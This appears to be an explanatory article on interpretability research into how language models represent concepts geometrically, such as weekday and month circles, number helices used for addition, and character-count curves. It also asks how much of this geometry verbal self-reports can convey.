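# Whether language models can put the geometry of their internal representations into words

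## Activations, features and what a verbal report could convey

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. To do this, it turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Researchers have found that some concepts form shapes in these numbers. The days of the week, for example, lie in order around a circle. Language models can also answer questions, including questions about themselves, so researchers can ask a model about such a shape, or give its numbers to a second model and ask that one. They don't yet know how much of the shape the answers convey.

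### From tokens to activations

Language models of the kind discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between token positions. In "The meeting is on Wednesday", they can add information about the meeting to the vector at "Wednesday". MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of network) process each position separately. Both kinds add their output to the current vector. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token is likely to come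 next.

Each layer adds its output to a token's vector, so the vector after any layer is the sum of the original token vector and all layer outputs so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is its value at one token position and one layer.

An activation in the residual stream is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The activation for "Wednesday" differs from layer to layer and from sentence to sentence, so researchers usually collect many examples and look at where the activations for "Wednesday" fall relative to those for "Tuesday" and "Thursday".

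The individual coordinates of the space have no special significance. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would change the numbers in every activation but leave the model's behavior unchanged.

### Tools for examining activations

Activations have thousands of dimensions, too many to view directly, so researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions along which a set of activations varies most, and plot the activations along those. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this for the open model Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* The activations for ages, temperatures, colours and days formed smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values next to each other.

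A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read some quantity from activations. A linear probe for "Wednesday" multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. A probe's accuracy can depend on how researchers define the quantity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

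Researchers test whether a model uses a representation by steering, which means changing an activation during a run to see how the model's behaviour changes. In the best-known case, which Lee and colleagues also describe, researchers at the AI company Anthropic strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers shifted along with them.

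Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require someone to decide beforehand what to look for. It is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It is trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with the number of directions used. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Such a dictionary might include a direction that is active on mentions of Wednesday.

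### The linear representation hypothesis

The SAE builds in a theory of how models store concepts. In this theory the basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the model represents, with one or more numerical coordinates. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, separate two claims within what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. One is that each feature is a single direction in activation space. The other is that an activation is a sparse sum of features, so that only a few out of very many are active at once. In symbols:

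x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each v is a fixed direction, and each f is a number that is zero for most inputs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds the condition that no f is negative, so a feature can only be absent or present to some degree.

Researchers think models have far more features than dimensions. If so, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles and must overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. The direction that stores a feature may therefore not be the best one for reading it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy". A probe reads "cat" perfectly if it is at right angles to the "happy" direction, even though it does not point exactly along "cat".

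Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and they object that many of these papers assume it without testing it. The claim that it holds for all features has counterexamples, such as the weekday circle. The weaker claim that it holds for some features is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time and specifying the model, layer and set of texts.

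Engels and colleagues keep the sparse sum but let a feature have more than one dimension. Each f can be a short list of numbers, and each v becomes a matrix V whose columns span a small subspace. They count a feature as truly multidimensional only if no rotation or shift breaks it into simpler parts. Latitude and longitude do not qualify if they vary independently. Dog breed does not qualify either if each breed has its own direction and only one is ever active. A circle qualifies because its horizontal coordinate leaves only two options for the vertical one, so the two are not independent, and most points need both.

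A feature manifold is the curve or surface on which the values of such a feature lie. It can place some values closer together than others. On a circle of weekdays, Wednesday is closer to Thursday than to Sunday, whereas the two distances would be equal if the model gave each weekday its own direction, all at right angles and equally strong. A manifold can also have more than one dimension. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) recovered a map of the night sky from the residual streams of several models with around 100 billion parameters, with a median error of 12–21° in the better cases.

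Researchers disagree about how much this weakens the hypothesis. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argued that the important properties are that features add together and that a feature's intensity corresponds to its length, rather than one-dimensionality. A circle can have both of these properties, with each point on it marking a ray from the origin. To test whether the circle is more than a collection of separate directions, Olah suggested checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) weakens the counterexample by showing that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional features. The choice of description may also be partly a matter of convenience. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model tracks line length, the same mechanism can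 sometimes be described equally well as discrete features or as one continuous curve.

### Three things a report could state

Suppose that a model reads "The meeting is on Wednesday" and that its activation at the last word contains an ideal weekday circle of radius 1. With Monday at 0° and a seventh of a turn for each day, Wednesday sits at about 103°. The weekday part of the activation is then

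cos(103°) · v₁ + sin(103°) · v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are two directions at right angles that span the plane of the circle. A report about this part of the activation could aim at any of three targets.

The value is which point is active. Here it is 103°, or in plain words "Wednesday".

The similarity structure is how near the points lie to each other. On the ideal circle, Tuesday and Thursday are 0.87 from Wednesday, Monday and Friday are 1.56 away, and Saturday and Sunday are 1.95 away. This structure belongs to all seven days together and stays the same whichever day is active. It also has a source outside the model, in the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, and proved that in word embedding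 models this kind of regularity governs the shape the points form.

The embedding is the pair of directions in activation space, v₁ and v₂, that the shape occupies. In a model with 4,000 dimensions, these two vectors consist of 8,000 numbers. The rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe would generally change these numbers but not the value or any of the distances.

A sentence can meet one target without meeting another. The table shows which targets each of four sentences meets in the example, assuming that the plane of the circle involves many coordinates.

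| Sentence | Value | Similarity structure | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The day is Wednesday." | right | not given | not given |
| "The day is Wednesday, on a straight line from Monday to Sunday." | right | wrong | not given |
| "The day is Friday, on a ring where Sunday is next to Monday." | wrong | right | not given |
| "The day is Wednesday, on that same ring, which lies in the first two coordinates." | right | right | wrong |

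The word "ring" is only partly right, because it conveys the order of the days but not the distances between them, which may be uneven in a real model. Olah warns in a note for Anthropic that a clean picture from the first few principal components can mislead here, because the dimensions that look like leftover noise may determine those distances.

### Using, describing, and two ways to fall short

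A person who says that Thursday follows Wednesday is giving a first-order readout, an answer about the world that uses a representation. If they explain their answer by saying "I ran through the days in my head", they are giving a self-description, a statement about their own representation or computation. The self-description can be mistaken even though the answer is correct. A model that answers "Thursday" and then adds that it stores the weekdays as a ring could likewise be wrong about the ring.

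A self-description can also be true by luck. A model trained on text about calendars could learn that the week repeats and describe its representations of weekdays as circular, regardless of how its activations were arranged.

A report can leave something out for two different reasons. One is a lack of access, meaning that information in an activation does not reach the processes that produce the report. A practised cyclist leans into a bend by the right amount but usually cannot say how far, because the information that guides the body does not reach the processes that produce speech. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe conscious access in people as a kind of broadcast, in which the brain selects one piece of information and makes it available to all its receiving processors. People can put that information into words because the processors for speech are among the receivers.

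Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports something comparable in Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers identified the direction in activation space that on average makes the model more likely to say that token. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks used information about the language, but only naming it depended on the directions tied to words. Those directions typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the model's representation of a concept. When the model had to name something it was thinking of, changing that part of the representation brought a substitute answer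 into its top five candidates in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for changing the rest.

Access can also depend on the question. The researchers found no number words among the model's active directions while it was only wrapping lines of text. When they asked how long a line was, number words appeared and the model answered "46". If a model doesn't mention something unprompted, that is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't.

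The other possible reason concerns expressibility, which is whether words can carry the information to a reader once it has reached the processes that produce a report. Someone who has just painted a wall can pick its colour out from a chart of fifty similar shades, but describing it over the telephone as "greenish blue" still leaves the listener with a dozen candidates. In the weekday example, an activation at 110° would lie slightly to the Thursday side of Wednesday, and the word "Wednesday" would leave out that offset.

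A lack of access and a lack of words can produce the same report. A model that answers "Wednesday" for an activation at 110° may have lost the extra 7° before the information reached its report, or may have had it available and used the nearest word. Better words would help only in the second case. The same doubt arises when the report comes from an activation-to-language decoder, a second language model that takes in the activation and describes it in text. Which of the value, the similarity structure and the embedding can words convey to a listener, and is the rest lost through a lack of access or a lack of words?

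## Circles for weekdays and months

On the ideal weekday circle, with a radius of 1, neighbouring days are about 51.4° apart. The straight-line distance between two points an angle θ apart is 2 sin(θ/2), so days that are one, two and three apart are separated by distances of 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95. No two days are more than three apart, because four days forward is the same as three days back.

A single direction in activation space cannot represent this pattern, because it gives each day only one number, a position on a line. If Monday is at 0 and Tuesday is at 0.87, Wednesday must be 0.87 from Tuesday, which puts it at 0 or 1.74, and neither is 1.56 from Monday. The error grows if the days continue along the line in calendar order, with Sunday ending up 5.21 from Monday instead of 0.87. One direction could still tell the seven days apart by giving each a different number, but preserving their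 similarity structure takes at least two directions.

### Two tests for an irreducible feature

Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible, and so not truly multidimensional, if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- The feature is separable, meaning that a and b are statistically independent: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).
- The feature is a mixture of two distributions that do not overlap, and in one of them b is always zero and only a varies.

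Any other feature is irreducible. Real activations are noisy and rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers replaced each with a score. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one part reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. A value near zero means that the feature is close to separable. On a circle the index is well above zero, because the two coordinates are not independent.

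The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

In two dimensions, this index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a line. The line can lie anywhere, and with ε = 0.1 the band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. A high value suggests a mixture. If a model gave each day of the week its own direction and all days were equally common, the coordinate for Wednesday would be zero on the six other days, so the index would be at least 6/7, or 86%. On the ideal circle, no such band holds more than two of the seven days, so the index is 2/7, or 29%.

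### How the circles turned up

Engels and colleagues searched the dictionaries of SAEs for irreducible features in general, rather than for weekdays in particular. An SAE could describe a circle with two directions, but it would then need both for nearly every point, which its training penalises. It therefore tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, with only a few active for any one point. Neighbouring directions are very similar, so grouping the dictionary by similarity should bring them together. In a trial on artificial data containing two circles, this grouping recovered both almost exactly.

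For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the researchers sorted about 25,000 dictionary directions from layer 7 into 1,000 groups. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results for about 500 groups. Three groups showed circular arrangements in the right order: days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century. On a score that combined the two indices, days ranked 9th out of 1,000, months 28th and years 15th. A different formula for combining the indices moved months down to 105th.

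In Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the same approach produced about 2,700 groups from 65,536 directions. The researchers inspected roughly 2,000 of them and again found days and months, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. They don't know whether such features are rare or the method misses them. The Mistral circles also contained some extra points, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

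The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks how strongly the feature is active, so the whole shape is more like a cone than a flat ring.

### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them calendar arithmetic prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Seven starting days and seven intervals make 49 weekday questions, and twelve starting months and twelve intervals make 144 month questions.

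| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles but scores about as well as random guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

For the two larger models, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the activation at the starting day onto a unit circle. They then changed the circle coordinates to those of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, to remove any other trace of the original day. Trying every alternative day or month gave 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. The effect weakened around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy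 the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

The researchers measured the effect as the score of the original answer minus the score of the answer for the new day, so a negative number means the new day scored higher. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58 with the probe's circle and −2.01 with the SAE's circle. With the same circles at layer 6, the probe's had no effect (0.029), whereas the SAE's still gave −2.32. The SAE's circle seems to be more stable across layers than the circle from a probe fitted to one layer. The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

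These interventions show that the circle alone can encode the starting day. They don't show that the model ignores everything else in normal use, since the researchers had averaged everything else away. Mistral's mistakes also fit poorly with simple rotation. It got all seven questions about "seven days from" a given day wrong, even though seven days is a full turn of the circle, back to the starting day. Of its 18 wrong answers, 13 were the day just before the correct one.

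The researchers also found a circle for the answer. They took the activations at the last token in layer 25 of Mistral and subtracted whatever could be predicted from the starting day alone or the interval alone. The remainder formed a clear circle, ordered by the day the model should name. They suggested that the model computes the answer by trigonometry, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, later found that Llama 3.1 8B adds the inputs as ordinary numbers before converting the sum to a month.

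In most of these plots the days form seven tight clumps with nothing in between. When Engels and colleagues used phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations shifted towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. This suggested a continuous circle, but later evidence in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) favours seven separate states.

### Why text produces circles

Karkada and colleagues trace the circles to how often words occur near each other. They work with word embedding models, which give every word one fixed vector and learn only from these co-occurrences. For each pair of words i and j, they compare how often the pair occurs together with how often it would by chance:

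M(i, j) ≈ log( P(i, j) / P(i) P(j) )

The principal components of the learned vectors come from the eigenvectors of this table, the lists of numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue is its scaling factor, and components with larger eigenvalues account for more of the variation.

Suppose that the association between two weekdays depends only on how far apart they are, with c₀ for a day and itself, c₁ for neighbours, and c₂ and c₃ for days two and three apart. Monday's row of the table is then c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₃, c₂, c₁, and each later row is the same list shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. Now give each day the cosine of its angle on the circle and multiply this list by the table. For a day at angle a, the two days that lie d steps ahead and d steps behind contribute

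c_d [cos(a + 51.4°d) + cos(a − 51.4°d)] = 2 c_d cos(51.4°d) · cos(a)

Every term contains cos(a), so the multiplication returns the original list times one number:

λ₁ = c₀ + 2c₁ cos(51.4°) + 2c₂ cos(102.9°) + 2c₃ cos(154.3°)

The list of sines has the same eigenvalue, λ₁, as the list of cosines. Using a day's cosine and sine as its two coordinates puts the days on a circle. Lists that complete two or three cycles a week are also eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λ₂ and λ₃ respectively. The only other eigenvector is a constant list, which researchers remove by subtracting the mean.

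If the association halves with each step (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8), the three eigenvalues are 1.29, 0.48 and 0.36. The largest belongs to the once-round circle, which holds 61% of the variation. A plot of the top two components therefore shows a clean circle but leaves out the other 39%, which affects the distances. With all the components included, days that are one, two and three steps apart are separated by distances of 1.00, 1.22 and 1.32. The furthest days are only 1.3 times as far apart as neighbours, compared with 2.2 times on the ideal circle.

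Karkada and colleagues proved the general result and tested it on months in English Wikipedia, where the association between two months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them. Their formula matched the relative sizes of the components, though usually not their absolute scale. The third component oscillates twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* uses the same mathematics to explain ripples in a model's character-counting curve. The two eigenvalues of each circle would be equal in a perfectly circulant table, but real text is only approximately symmetric. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports values for months of 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second, measured after removing most occurrences of "may" because the verb had swamped the month.

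The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues set all associations between months to zero, the vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words also provide information about that order. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

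The proofs cover only word embedding models. For language models, the evidence is that the predicted shapes match those observed in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Language models, unlike fixed word vectors, can also use context. When Gemma was given "May" alone, its representation of the word was off the circle at every layer. When "May" came after "The month of the year is", the distortion faded over successive layers.

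Compression also affects whether a circle forms. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, researchers trained a small network to compress a record of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage into far fewer numbers, and then to reconstruct it. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" on December's side, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The circle faded as the researchers let the network use more numbers. In a simpler version with twelve cyclically correlated features, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, but when it had twelve, it gave each feature its own direction at right angles to the rest.

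This network did not have to answer calendar questions, so its circle was a by-product of storing correlated words efficiently. The same researchers contrast it with small networks trained on clock-style addition, where the inputs have no such correlations and a circle forms because the network needs sines and cosines to compute the answer. Accuracy was 94% when only those coordinates were kept and 3% when they were removed. A plot alone cannot distinguish the two origins. GPT-2's circles seem more like a by-product, because the model has almost no ability at calendar arithmetic.

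### From closeness to distance along the curve

Researchers often compare activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) worked out when cosine similarity reveals distances between concepts. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as dates and the number of days between them. They assume that values and directions in activation space correspond one to one and continuously. They also assume that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth function g of the squared distance and falls as the distance grows.

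For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. Over a small step of size d, this is about −2g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero, so the step in activation space has length √(−2g′(0)) · d. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem:

length along the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length along the feature

The factor is the same everywhere, so the length of the shortest route along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept. Cosine similarity may not directly measure that distance for values far apart, because the curve may bend back on itself. The theorem also requires a continuous path between values, which doesn't exist if a model stores only seven separate weekdays.

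Modell and colleagues tested this on dates and colours in an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, and on years in GPT-2. For dates, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distance in the calendar. Years were in nearly perfect order, but recent years were too far apart to fit a linear timeline. The correlation reached 0.99 only after the researchers switched to a logarithmic scale counted back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. They chose that scale after the linear one failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The evidence for colours was weaker still. The method also required them to keep only a few principal components for dates and colours, and the discarded ones often had clear structure. When they replotted the weekday and month circles from Mistral in three dimensions, both loops rose and fell along the third dimension.

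### Which shape fits which concept

A plot that looks round does not rule out other shapes. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, made the choice of shape into a test. The user first specifies the distances that a shape would imply. For a circle they are

d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))

where δ is the fraction of the cycle between two values. Setting δ to 1/7, 2/7 and 3/7 gives the three distances on the ideal weekday circle. The method then looks for a linear projection W of the activations x that reproduces these distances, by minimising

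Σ ( ‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ² )²

It scores the result on activations it did not use for fitting. The score, called stress, is the squared error in the distances divided by the sum of the squared target distances, so 0 is a perfect fit. Repeating this for a line, a logarithmic line, a semicircle, separate clusters and other candidates shows which shape fits best.

Tiblias and colleagues applied the test to models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Their prompts described three people who each did something at a stated time, followed by a question such as who did it first. Dates fitted a circle best. Durations and frequencies such as "every 3 days" fitted a logarithmic line, but this may be because the researchers spaced their examples logarithmically. Different shapes often had similar scores, so identifying the best fit took many repetitions and significance tests. The test can also compare only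 the shapes on its list.

Adding noise to the projection for dates lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, even when the projection had only two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The shape also changed when the prompt asked who was born in spring instead of who came first. The dates were the same, but by the last token the activations had formed clusters for the seasons. Whether "dates lie on a circle" correctly describes a model's activations can therefore depend on the question.

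## Helices for numbers and curves for character counts

A circle suits weekdays and months because they repeat. The last digits of numbers also repeat, but a circle of last digits would put 36 and 46 at the same point even though they differ in size. Adding a direction for size separates them and turns the circle into a helix.

### The number helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for such a helix in three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

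The researchers first collected GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 and searched them for regular repetition. Strong patterns recurred every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose in nearly a straight line. They combined both findings in a formula for the activation of a number a:

h(a) = a · v + Σ [ cos(360° · a/T) · p_T + sin(360° · a/T) · q_T ]

The sum runs over the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers included 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten, and they fitted the directions v, p_T and q_T by linear regression. A single period would give an ordinary helix, but four give a path through nine dimensions, or eight in practice, because the sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number.

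The formula also implies a similarity structure. If the directions are at right angles and the circle for period T has radius r_T, the squared distance between two numbers n apart is

n² · |v|² + Σ 4 r_T² sin²(180° · n/T)

When two numbers differ by 10, the distance terms for periods 2, 5 and 10 are all zero, so 36 can be represented closer to 46 than to 41. In GPT-J's activations, the similarity between numbers shows a clear pattern that repeats every ten.

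To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, such as 12 + 59 instead of 36 + 59. They replaced the activation at "12" with the helix's point for 36 and measured how much the score for 95 rose. At the best layer, the average gain was 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. Nine principal components gave a gain of 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09. The helix's circles without the linear term gave 6.83, so they account for most of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, which suggests that the formula would not fit just any data. Deleting the helix's directions hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole activation.

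The helix worked almost as well for subtracting 23. For multiplying by 1.5, it recovered only 5.16 of a possible 7.86. It did worse than the principal components on this task, on integer division, and on a simple equation, so the activations probably contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

### Adding on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning these circles like the hand of a clock. Take 36 + 59. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. The angles sum to 540°, which is 180° after removing a full turn. That is five steps of 36°, so the answer ends in 5. The other circles work the same way:

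| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum, without full turns | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The numbers 85, 95 and 105 share the same position on the three circles with short periods. The circle with period 100 must therefore supply the tens digit, and the linear term must separate 95 from 195. The period-100 circle could supply the last digit too, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would blur them. The linear term has the same problem. Adding positions along a line fitted to GPT-J's numbers gave the right sum less than 20% of the time, even though the line fitted very well (R² = 0.997, where 1 is perfect). GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

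*Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication errors, describes earlier work that found a similar split between MLP layers, which approximated the size of an answer with slow waves, and attention layers, which used fast waves for remainders.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high, and an error of ten doesn't change a number's position on the three short circles. Failure to carry does not seem to explain the answers that were ten too low, because the last digits were no more likely to add up to ten or more in those problems than in others.

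In GPT-J, attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) copy the helices for both numbers to the last token of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers. Twenty of the 448 heads accounted for 84% of the effect of all heads. In some layers, the nine-term helix for the sum described the last token better than 27 principal components did.

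How the MLP layers build the new helix is still unknown. Adding the vectors for 36 and 59 would add their linear terms correctly, but it would not add their angles. That takes an identity such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

With x = 216° and y = 324°, the right-hand side is (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180°. To use this formula, the model would have to multiply coordinates, and the researchers could not find where it does so. Their evidence for the Clock algorithm was also weaker in Llama, which may also use other methods. Feucht and colleagues did isolate 28 neurons in Llama that write to circles of this kind, which the model also uses for month problems.

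Periodic patterns alone would be poor evidence for any of this. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its token embedding, the vector a model looks up for it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 85 on a small transformer. They scored at chance on an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text, although its period-10 pattern was stronger.

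Such a pattern shows only that the averages for numbers ending in 5 and numbers ending in 6 differ. The two groups still overlap if individual numbers vary widely around those averages. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one drawn at the usual frequencies, the peaks remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The case for the helix therefore depends on the interventions.

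### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Unlike the numbers in a sum, the length of a line of text isn't written in the prompt, so a model has to work it out. Many emails and source files have a maximum line width, and to continue them a model must predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability.

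In the main example, the lines are up to 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight remain, so Haiku predicts a newline.

Haiku's token embeddings contain the length of each token, and five attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a rough character count. Each head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so the attention left on the newline indicates how many tokens have passed. The head multiplies the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then corrects the result if recent tokens are unusually long or short. For example, a head that attends to the newline for four tokens starts from an estimate of 16 characters.

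Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the heads switch over at different points, so their sum is curved. Together, the five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding six more, mostly from the second layer, raises it to 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance in these averages. The averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components, but a linear probe could still read the count with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe's success therefore doesn't prove that a model stores a quantity along a straight line.

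The extra dimensions give the model finer resolution. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very long vectors at the far end or gaps so small that noise would obscure them. A single circle would keep the vectors short but put neighbouring counts only 2.4° apart. A curve that bends through more dimensions is longer, so it can space neighbours further apart while keeping all the vectors about the same length. The bends also bring some distant counts slightly closer together, which the researchers call ringing.

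Curves also make it possible to compare the count with the line width. An attention head multiplies a vector from the current token, the query, by a vector from an earlier token, the key. If the count i and the width k each lay along one direction, the result would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing along the line and has no special value near its end. Suppose instead that they lie on circles, at angles θ(i) and θ(k), and that the head rotates one circle by a fixed angle φ. The result is then

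cos( θ(k) − θ(i) − φ )

which peaks when the width exceeds the count by a set amount, whatever the width is.

Haiku does something similar with its more complicated curves. At the newline token that ends each line, it represents the line's width on a separate curve. "Boundary heads" twist the two curves relative to each other so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. As a result, a head attends strongly to the newline when the end of the line is near. One head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so Haiku combines about three heads with different offsets. Their summed output traces a curve for the number of characters remaining, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variance.

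About 90% of the way through its layers, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. It should break the line when the word is longer than the remaining space, and this arrangement lets a flat boundary separate those cases from the rest. On real text, the boundary ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time.

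Interventions support this account. Deleting the subspace for the count from one early layer had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers replaced the six coordinates for 42 characters with the averages for other counts, and Haiku's prediction of a newline changed accordingly. Changing the estimate of characters remaining had a similar effect.

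The researchers also created an illusion by inserting "@@" into the prose example without changing the line's length, which disrupted the newline prediction. In records of code changes, "@@" is a delimiter after which the count may need to restart, and some counting heads attend to it as well as to newlines. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The illusion also worked when they asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter, so its explicit answers about length may depend on some of the same heads.

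### The counting curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested five families of open models on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives results for some of them, with the probe and variance figures from each model's best layer.

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Probe for the count (R²) | Variance in top three components |
|---|---|---|---|
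| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia 410M, so size does not explain the differences. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more. The two Pythia models have similar probe scores but very different accuracy, so a count that a probe can read is not enough for high accuracy. In the stronger models, the curve made one full turn in about 155 characters, which is close to the line width. The period may therefore reflect the test texts rather than anything fixed in the models.

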